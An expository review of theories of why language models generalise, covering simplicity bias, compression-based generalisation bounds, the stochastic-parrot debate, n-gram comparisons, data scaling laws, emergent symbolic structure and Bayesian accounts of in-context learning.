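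Neural networks have no explicit penalty of this kind, and researchers disagree about where their preference for simple solutions comes from. Zhang and colleagues pointed to gradient descent, which in linear models finds the solution with small weights. Wilson thinks the training algorithm matters less. In some experiments, researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. On this view, among the settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more of the parameter space than those that generalise badly. Adding parameters can increase that imbalance, which would explain why larger networks often have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

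### An inbuilt Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly networks follow it in a setting small enough to analyse in full. The networks had to learn a function that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers estimated each function's complexity, K, from how well its string compresses.

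In one experiment, researchers drew the parameters of an untrained network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of getting a particular function of complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel and the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. A slightly weaker preference for simple functions would not offset the larger number of complex ones. If the probability fell as 2⁻⁰·⁸ᴷ, functions of complexity 100 would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

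Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference causes generalisation by changing it and leaving the rest of the network alone. They used a type of network in which the preference weakens as the initial parameters become more widely spread. They trained each version on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks with the normal preference did well and those with the weakened preference did considerably worse. Even the weakened networks gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

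The researchers could also predict how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be without running the training. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001, of passing 64 random training cases. They multiplied each function's probability of passing by the probability that an untrained network computes it, and this gave a good estimate. The result suggests that, in these small networks, much of the bias exists before training starts.

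Networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 also generalised worse when their initial parameters were more widely spread, though these networks were too large for the full calculation. None of these experiments used language models, and Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress of systems such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training introduces. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* does provide some direct evidence from language models, finding that they favour number sequences with short descriptions even before any training.

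### From a short description to a guarantee

A preference for simple functions is useful only if simple functions that fit the training data also tend to do well on new data. A standard theorem, the countable-hypothesis bound, connects the two. Let R(h) be the expected loss of a rule h on new data and R̂(h) its average loss on m independent training examples, and suppose that all losses lie in a range of width Δ. For a rule that someone chose before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a misleading training result:

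Prob[R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²).

A trained model is not chosen in advance. Training selects it because it does well on these particular examples, and among enough rules some will do well by luck. The guarantee therefore has to hold for all candidate rules at once. Before looking at the data, we give each rule a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. We also choose a total probability of failure δ, for example 1%, and allot the share P(h)δ of it to rule h. Setting the right-hand side above equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives the margin for that rule. The probability that any rule exceeds its own margin is at most the sum of all the shares, which is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

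R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m].

The guaranteed gap is small if the rule had a large weight from the start, and a model that can be compressed into a small file can have a large weight. One can use the weights 2⁻ᴸ from Solomonoff's theory, where L is now the length in bits of a model's codeword. These weights add up to at most 1 if no codeword is the beginning of another. With them, log 1/P(h) is 0.693 × L, and L is the size of the compressed file in bits, apart from a small correction.

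Suppose the loss is an error rate, δ is 1% and there are a million examples. For a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 6 percentage points. At a million bits, the limit rises to 59 points. At three million bits, it exceeds 100 points, so the bound is vacuous (it guarantees nothing).

The bound also distinguishes random labels from true ones in the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the photographs could read these labels off a network that has memorised them, so the network almost certainly can't be compressed below that size. With 50,000 examples, the bound therefore allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. For true labels, Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

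### Bounds for language models

Text does not meet the theorem's conditions. Tokens in a document depend on one another, and the loss on a token has no upper limit, because a model may give it a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) avoided the dependence between tokens by treating whole documents as the examples. They limited the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into each prediction. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model had to be tiny when compressed. They made it compressible by letting training change the parameters in only a limited number of randomly chosen directions.

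A compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a guaranteed loss of at most 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but the compression made the model much worse. Its actual loss on new text was 10.5 bits, compared with 4.4 for an ordinary GPT-2, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The ordinary model was too large to have a useful guarantee.

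A second paper from the same group, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues' *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counted every token as an example. At each position, its method compares the loss on the actual token with the average loss if the source drew that token again after the same preceding text. Given that text, the difference is zero on average, however strongly the tokens depend on one another, and the average of many such differences stays close to zero. With over a trillion tokens, the researchers could use models compressed only by rounding their parameters after training. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which writes good text.

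Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by taking into account how much the losses vary. The main quantity in their formula is the complexity C, the size of the compressed model per training token:

C ≈ (N/D) × b × log 2,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits per parameter. In the earlier token-level bound the main term grew with the square root of this quantity. In the new one it grows with C itself, which is smaller when C is well below 1.

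Their worked example uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and one parameter for every 20 training tokens. C is then about 0.10, which they round up to 1/9. The table gives the four terms of the bound in nats, the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

| Term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, multiplied by the loss of uniform guessing | C log V | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 |
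| Variation of the loss between tokens | Σ √C | 1/30 ≈ 0.03 |
| Cost of mixing in the uniform distribution | √(2C) | 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47 |
| Loss added by rounding the parameters | measured directly | 0.10 |

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the losses on individual tokens differ from those expected under the model's own probabilities. The terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2, so the rounded and smoothed model is guaranteed a loss below roughly 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform guessing.

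Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, and found that it became tighter as the models grew. Their models were compute-optimal, meaning that the ratio of size to data gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At this ratio the data grow as fast as the model, so N/D and the largest term stay constant. The bound tightened because larger models had less variable losses, with Σ falling towards about 0.27, and lost less accuracy when their parameters were rounded. A Σ of 0.27 is higher than in the worked example, but would add only about 0.06 to the total.

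Another way of measuring the model's size suggests that even the largest term should shrink. The information a model absorbs from its data is at most the area between its training curve and its final loss, plus a small constant. In Pythia, this area grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data. With a hundred times more data, a model would then absorb about ten times more information, and the information per token would fall to a tenth. At the sizes tested, this method gave weaker bounds than rounding, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to give stronger ones at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. They do not explain why training curves have this shape.

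### What the bounds leave open

A bound of 1.8 nats is very loose, since the measured gap in language models is close to zero. Some slack is inevitable because the bound is a worst-case guarantee that relies only on the training data and the size of the model. The bound does show that memorisation alone can't account for the low training loss, but not that compressibility accounts for all of the success, because a gap of 1.8 nats and a gap near zero are both consistent with it.

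The token-level bounds also guarantee less than the word "generalisation" suggests, because they cover new next tokens after passages in the training data, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that these tokens are often hard to predict, for example at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on them by repeating what it has seen. In a comparison of GPT-2 models, an estimate of the quantity they bound also had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that the quantity is relevant, but it comes from only a few models and is not part of the theorem.

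A bound on next-token loss does not limit how many false statements a model makes, because a model that predicts a source well will also predict the falsehoods that the source repeats. The theorems also do not cover inputs of a new kind, because they assume that new data come from the same process as the training data. Hume said that no experience could justify this assumption.

Sterkenburg and colleagues question whether simplicity explains anything here. The length of a description depends on the encoding, as with the language that had a single command for the cubic. Counting parameters is no better, because the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but can reproduce any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of suitably chosen points. The classical theorems avoid this difficulty because they concern the capacity of a whole family of rules, so a small family of complicated rules has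 the same guarantee as a small family of simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparably robust theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation, and they argue that the new explanations instead assume, without defence, that simple solutions tend to be right.

Wilson had already answered part of this objection. Switching between programming languages typically changes the description length by no more than a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data. The bound also holds for any weights chosen in advance, whether or not they reflect the truth. But this second point also supports Sterkenburg and colleagues, because a code that gave short names to contrived functions would yield equally valid guarantees. The theorem itself therefore does not favour functions that people would call simple. The guarantee is useful because trained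 networks are short in ordinary codes and fit real data, and the theorem explains neither fact. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues help explain the first. How often a random network computes a given function does not depend on any description language, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

### What theory can predict today

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that theorists should put accurate predictions of typical behaviour ahead of worst-case guarantees. The paper compares such a theory to mechanics in physics, which describes the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Parts of the theory already exist. Researchers can solve the training of certain simplified networks exactly and calculate how some networks behave as their width approaches infinity. Simple formulas describe how loss falls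 with scale, and developers use them to divide computation between model size and data. Theory also lets developers tune settings on a small model, such as the size of the training steps, and transfer them to a large one.

Simon and colleagues nevertheless call current understanding "primitive" and acknowledge that theory has little influence on everyday practice, where developers still find most methods by trial and error. Wilson likewise says it is an open question why larger models compress better, and that the ability of networks to learn useful representations remains poorly understood. These gaps remain even though researchers can record every parameter and every step of training. They can also read all the training text, but nobody has yet found a simple mathematical description of its structure.

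## The view that models recombine the statistics of text

Some patterns in text are easy to count. "Peanut" often comes right before "butter", and a story that mentions a dog is more likely than other stories to mention a tail a few sentences later. On one view, a language model learns an enormous number of such associations, over longer and longer stretches of text, and needs nothing more to write fluently. On this view, it can write new sentences by combining associations it has already learned.

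The idea that statistics might be enough for learning language is older than language models. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear contain too little evidence to learn a language from. Others replied that the regularities in those sentences may suffice, and experiments in the 1990s showed that eight-month-old infants pick up statistical patterns in speech. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) consider the success of language models decisive evidence that exposure to text alone can produce rich linguistic competence. It is less clear whether these models understand what they write, or whether they learn anything beyond the statistics of their training text.

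### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form (the text itself) has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the speaker's communicative intent. Training text contains the forms but not the intents, and on this definition, adding more text does not supply the missing intents.

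Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the undersea cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk well, but when the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

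Today's chatbots answer questions like this one easily. A defender of the argument can reply that the web contains far more advice about bears than the telegraph cable carried, so the chatbot's success still depends only on form. If that reply is accepted, no answer could be evidence against the argument, because it rests on a definition of meaning and not on a prediction about behaviour. The argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict strings, which is how *Climbing towards NLU* defines "language model". Post-training can add other information, such as whether a program runs correctly.

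The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. The phrase describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together word sequences from its training data, using information about how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". Readers find the result meaningful because they are used to looking for an intention behind language. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender explains that the phrase was meant to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text, and denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot". *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues instead, from tasks that resemble invented languages, that models form abstractions by way of meaning.

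The word "haphazardly" is misleading if it suggests that any plausible combination will do, because training penalises every departure from the probabilities of real text. Researchers can partly test how far stitching explains a model's output by counting sequences in the training data and comparing the counts with the model's predictions.

### How much simple counting explains

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using counts from the training text. If "the cat" occurs 200 times in the training text and "sat" follows it 30 times, a 3-gram model gives "sat" a probability of 0.15 after "the cat". Longer contexts are more informative, but most of them never occur in the training text, so the model has no counts for them. A common remedy is to back off, which means dropping the earliest tokens until the remaining context does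 occur.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares such counts with the predictions of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The paper's rules use up to seven tokens of context and can keep each token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. In one children's story, the text "Roxy loved to" continued with "climb", but both the transformer and the rule that best matched it predicted "play". That rule counted what came next wherever the training stories contained a full stop, any one token and then "loved to".

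For each prediction, Nguyen searched for the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both ranked the same token as most likely. One transformer, with 160 million parameters, was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The other, with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the rule and the transformer had the same top prediction on text from outside the training data.

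| Rules available (up to seven tokens of context) | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Back-off only, with no choice of rule | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Keep the most recent tokens, any number of them | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Keep or drop each token | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Keep, drop or replace each token with a wildcard | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The figures of 79% and 68% are high for such simple rules, but they come from choosing a rule after seeing the transformer's answer. Only the first row tests a procedure fixed in advance. With several hundred rules to choose from, some agreement is bound to occur by chance, so Nguyen also measured how far apart the full distributions were. On average, 27% of the best rule's probability on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia would have to move to other tokens to match the transformer's distribution. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions and not an explanation,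 because they don't determine which rule will fit next.

The choice of rule seems to be an important part of what the model learns. Early in training, the transformer's predictions moved closer to rules with short contexts. Later they moved away from rules with four tokens or fewer and kept approaching those with six or seven. The rules that matched best also became better at predicting the actual text, even after the transformer's predictions had stopped getting closer to them. On TinyStories, increasing the model's size from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised the share of correctly predicted tokens from 63% to 67%, but agreement with the best rule stayed at about 79%.

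Between a fifth and a third of top predictions matched none of the rules, and the rules don't cover anything that depends on more than seven tokens or on categories of words. Nguyen considers it clear that leading models go well beyond these rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. A richer set of rules might use categories instead of individual tokens, but nobody has written one.

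### How usable context grows with data

The shift from shorter to longer contexts may also explain how quickly models improve with more data. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as model size, data or computation grows. For data, it usually has the form

loss = floor + constant × P^(−α),

where P is the number of training tokens. Developers had long measured the exponent α by training models of increasing size on increasing amounts of text. Cagnetta and colleagues were the first to calculate it for language models from measured properties of real text.

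One of these properties is how much the preceding context helps predict the next token. Let H(n) be the entropy of the next token for someone who knows the previous n tokens and the true statistics of the text. As n grows, H(n) falls towards a limit H(∞), and the difference H(n) − H(∞) shrinks roughly as n^(−γ).

The other is how strongly distant tokens are associated. For every pair of tokens, one can measure how often the second occurs n places after the first and subtract the frequency expected if they were unrelated. The results for each n form a matrix, whose largest singular value measures the strongest pattern of association at that distance. This value falls roughly as n^(−β).

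A model has only a finite sample of text, so chance also produces apparent associations, with a typical size of about 1/√P. A real association is detectable only if it is larger than this noise:

n^(−β) > c/√P, which means n < constant × P^(1/(2β)).

The usable context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of all the tokens within that distance and none beyond it, its excess loss is H(n) − H(∞) at the longest usable n. Inserting P^(1/(2β)) for n in n^(−γ) gives

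loss − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185. In the second dataset, WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, correlations fade slightly faster and extra context reduces the entropy more slowly.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (benefit of context) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (fading of correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
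| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Usable context with ten times more data | 3.7 times longer | 3.4 times longer |
| Excess loss with ten times more data | 35% lower | 28% lower |

At these rates, halving the excess loss takes more than 40 times as much data for TinyStories and more than 130 times as much for WikiText.

The researchers measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not measure γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Instead, they estimated it from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. Several types of network gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The researchers did not fit any part of the exponent to the learning curve it is supposed to predict.

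To test the prediction, they trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks from scratch on increasing amounts of each dataset. The overall loss fell at about the predicted rate. The measured exponents agreed with the prediction, within their uncertainty, at all eight points on the WikiText learning curve and at up to ten of the first twelve points on the TinyStories curve.

A stricter test used a separate learning curve for each context length. According to the theory, a model needs an amount of data proportional to n^(2β) before it can use a context of n tokens, and using that context leads to a loss proportional to n^(−γ). Dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ) should therefore make all the curves coincide, and they largely did. One exception was the LLaMA-style network on TinyStories, whose curves coincided better with a β between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured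 0.88.

The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the tokens within its range. In the experiments, the loss for contexts of up to twelve tokens did approach its limit faster than the overall scaling law. Even the largest training sets made only a few tens of tokens usable, or roughly a few sentences. Developers train current models on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and nobody knows whether the same relation holds at that scale. On WikiText, the correlations already follow a different curve beyond about 32 tokens.

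### Power laws without power laws in the data

In this theory, the power law for the loss comes from two power laws in the text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that it can also arise from data without power laws. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points with 50,000 connections between them. Each sequence starts at one point and moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. Every point is about equally common, and correlations fade exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. The loss of small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted the data-scaling results much worse.

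Even simple counting produces a power law here. The best prediction depends only on the current point, so a learner needs only to estimate a table of probabilities, and its average excess loss falls in proportion to 1/P. A power law is therefore not evidence of any particular structure in the data. The evidence for Cagnetta and colleagues' explanation is the match in the exponents and in the rescaled curves.

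Barkeshli and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly simplified versions of English, generated by small transformers and finally by a 2-gram model. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5, from real web text down to the 2-gram text. In 2-gram text, only the last token helps to predict the next one, so longer usable contexts cannot explain that power law. An exponent of 0.5 is much higher than 0.185 or 0.141. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Barkeshli and colleagues fit a floor to each learning curve, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled their curves without subtracting one. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent appear less than half as large. The two groups also used different texts, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

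### From statistics to symbols

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory suggests that a model is more than a store of text statistics, even if those statistics determine how fast it improves. They expect the predicted exponent to hold for deep networks but not for n-gram models or shallow networks, which cannot learn quickly enough within the usable context. A 2-gram table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, and every further token of context multiplies that number by 50,000. In earlier experiments, shallow networks failed to learn even simple artificial grammars, which supports this expectation. The statistics of a text are the same for every learner, so the difference must come from what the learner does with them.

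In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for the result inside trained networks. Adding the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent individual words would lose the words' order. If "cats" is 2 and "dogs" is 5, and we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to 7. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, the first sentence becomes (2, 5) and the second (5, 2). Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and are stretched and rotated, so someone reading the numbers can't see the structure.

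The researchers fitted an equation of this form to a network's vectors, replaced the vectors with the equation's output and checked whether the network still gave correct answers. They tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of sentence conversion. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task, even when they replaced the vectors for the input in all layers. The method worked best with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". An equation that recorded only which words were present did worse.

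They also edited parts of the structure. For the expression −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the component for 3 in its position and added the component for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. In sentences, they moved an adjective from the object to the subject by changing only its role. Across 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended new answer 90% of the time on average. This is stronger evidence than Nguyen's agreement rates because it shows that the model uses the structure, not just that an observer can use the structure to describe the model's predictions.

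The structure is only approximate, however. In a separate test, McCoy and colleagues trained a small decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. For complicated sentences, the decoder was completely right 71% of the time when it used the model's own vectors and 96% of the time when it used the fitted equation's cleaner versions. The researchers conclude that networks approach symbolic systems without fully becoming them, and suggest that the deviations may help with the less rule-like parts of language. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that McCoy compared this to a pointillist painting, in which the dots form a pattern only when seen from a distance.

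In earlier research that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A representation built from words and roles should handle a familiar word in an unfamiliar role, so perhaps training builds that structure only for combinations that occur in the data. The new experiments can't rule this out, because the researchers withheld some combinations when fitting the equation but not when training the networks. McCoy's earlier work also found that language models do worse on tasks that are rare in their training text. The equation also describes the finished vectors without explaining how the network computes them, and researchers had to propose the roles themselves.

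These results count against the view that a model only stitches remembered sequences together, but not against Bender and Koller's argument about meaning. Grammatical subjects and objects, and the variables in a program, are all part of linguistic form, and a network could track them perfectly without any connection to what a speaker intends. McCoy and colleagues note that symbolic structure may emerge only because people, who use symbols, produced the training data. Answering Bender and Koller would require showing that text also contains enough evidence about its writers and their world for a model to infer something about them.

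## The view that models infer the process behind the text

Every text has causes, such as the writer's purpose, the topic or the state of a game, and knowing them makes the text easier to predict. "Marie Curie was" may continue with "Polish" in a list of nationalities, but in ordinary prose it more often continues with "a" or "born". A good predictor therefore needs some estimate of what kind of document the text comes from. On this view, next-token training pushes models towards estimating hidden causes, and models generalise because new text often has familiar causes. Text would then contain at least some evidence of the communicative intents that Bender and Koller consider missing from it.

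### Weighing hypotheses about a prompt

Suppose a prompt comes either from a list of nationalities or from ordinary biographical prose. Lists are rarer, so the model starts by giving the list a probability of 0.1 and the prose 0.9. The prompt then contains three lines such as "Albert Einstein was German", each of them four times as likely in a list as in prose (these numbers are invented). By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of the list by 4:

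1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, which is a probability of 64/73 ≈ 0.88.

The list has a probability of 0.31 after one example and 0.64 after two. At no point does the model have to commit itself to one hypothesis, because the next-token distribution averages over both. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.80 after "Marie Curie was" in a list and 0.05 in prose, then

P("Polish") = 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.05 ≈ 0.71.

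Without the three examples, the same average would be about 0.13. Solomonoff's predictor works in the same way, but averages over every possible program instead of two hypotheses.

If documents come from a mixture of hidden sources, no predictor has a lower expected loss than one that starts with the correct prior and averages like this. Training therefore rewards a network for producing these probabilities, but the network does not have to produce them by listing hypotheses and multiplying odds. Evidence that a model's predictions look Bayesian does not show how the model computes them.

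### In-context learning as a choice among known tasks

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. GPT-3's ability to do this surprised researchers, because pretraining had never explicitly taught the model to learn from examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers a hidden "concept" that the examples share, as it has to do during pretraining to continue documents coherently.

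They proved a version of this for text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer can't see and emits a token at each step. In their setting, each document has one concept, which determines how likely each move between states is. After n examples, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to the right one θ* changes by the factor

p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) = exp(n · r),

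where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the calculation above, r is −log 4, or about −1.39, so the rival loses three quarters of its relative weight with every example. As long as r stays below some negative number, the rival's weight falls towards zero.

The difficulty is that prompts look odd by the standards of pretraining text. A biography rarely goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such unnatural joins could favour the wrong concept. The theorem therefore requires that, for every rival concept,

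information per example in favour of the right concept > possible error from the joins.

The left side is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each token of the example. Each divergence measures how far, on average, the rival's prediction for that token is from the correct one. If the condition holds, the prediction becomes optimal as the number of examples grows. Longer examples add terms to the left side and none to the right, so the content of the examples helps the prediction, as well as their number.

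The proof assumes that the network has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the distribution includes the prompt's concept. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues trained small ones on about 10 million artificial tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when it contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts, and when the prompts used concepts from outside the training text.

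The theory does not account for two results. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out pretraining text, but their in-context accuracy was 81% and 85% respectively, and an older type of network with a slightly higher loss reached 96%. Pretraining loss alone therefore did not determine how well a network learned from examples. Reordering four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

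### Known tasks or any task of the same kind

Choosing among five known concepts is a limited form of generalisation. In other experiments, networks also handled tasks that were not in their training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) investigates when each behaviour occurs. In one of its three settings, every training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own proportions of ball types.

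A memorising predictor infers which of the D training urns the balls come from. A generalising predictor allows for an urn with any proportions, which leads to Laplace's rule for several possible outcomes. Both are Bayesian but have different priors. The memorising predictor does better on the training urns, and the generalising predictor does better on new ones.

Transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when D was small and like the generalising one when D was large. At intermediate values, they generalised early in training and later went over to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain these shifts with a formula for the log odds of memorising:

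log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is the extra penalty for its complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants α and γ describe how fast evidence accumulates. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence and the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. As N grows, the first term overtakes the second. A memorising predictor has to store every urn, so a larger D raises ΔK and delays the change. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which it happens:

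N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

The exponent is greater than 1, so the time grows faster than the complexity penalty. In the experiments, the time did grow faster than linearly with D. The researchers fitted only three numbers in each setting (α, γ and the weight given to complexity), and the formula also predicted networks' outputs under conditions not used for fitting. In a regression task, it explained 97% of the variation on average. Wider networks memorised more, which corresponds to a weaker penalty for complexity.

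The preference for short descriptions thus appears again here, as a prior over whole strategies. The evidence comes from small networks in settings where two strategies account for nearly all behaviour, and a language model may have many more. Some researchers had called the generalising strategy non-Bayesian, because the optimal choice for the training tasks is to memorise them. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that it is approximately Bayesian if one assumes a bias towards simplicity. However, almost any behaviour can count as Bayesian if the prior can be adjusted after the fact, so a stricter test has to work for every prior.

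### Learning from one's own output

Suppose the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian predictor may then generate further observations from its own predictions and update on them, but on average this must leave its prediction unchanged. After ten successes in ten trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 for another. If the predictor generates a success, the probability rises to 12/13. If it generates a failure, it falls to 11/13. The average is

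11/12 × 12/13 + 1/12 × 11/13 = 11/12.

This is the martingale property, and it holds for every prior. If a model violates it, its predictions change on average without any new information.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They showed the models 50 flips of a biased coin and had them generate more. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly fell outside the expected range. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell outside it when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the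 hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues acknowledge that long sequences are a severe test. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They therefore concentrated on short sequences and looked for large violations. They also suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 in the coin experiment.

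Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they measure how much the violations increase a model's loss. If b is the Bayesian prediction and q is the model's, the expected extra loss at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, Σ b log(b/q). They tested two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, after 256 random symbols, and mixed 1% of the uniform distribution into the predictions before calculating the divergence. With two possible symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. With four possible symbols, it was about twice as large. For comparison, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

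They traced the sensitivity to order to positional encoding, the signals that mark each token's position in a transformer's input. Small transformers that they trained without these signals gave the same prediction for every order of the same symbols. Models need the signals for ordinary text, because its meaning usually depends on word order. But sensitivity to order can noticeably worsen predictions. In a test of factual question answering, averaging predictions over different orders of the supporting passages lowered Qwen2.5's loss by 0.10 nats per token, but Llama 3.1's by only 0.01.

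A model with a low extra loss predicts nearly as well as a Bayesian, but it might do so by another method. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared Qwen2.5 with a predictor that uses the observed frequencies. After four draws from four possible symbols, the smaller model's predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones, largely because frequency counting gives zero probability to symbols that have not yet appeared. A comparison with Laplace's rule, which is itself Bayesian, showed no consistent difference. The experiment therefore rules out naive counting, but it can't distinguish inference about a hidden cause from learned smoothing of the counts.

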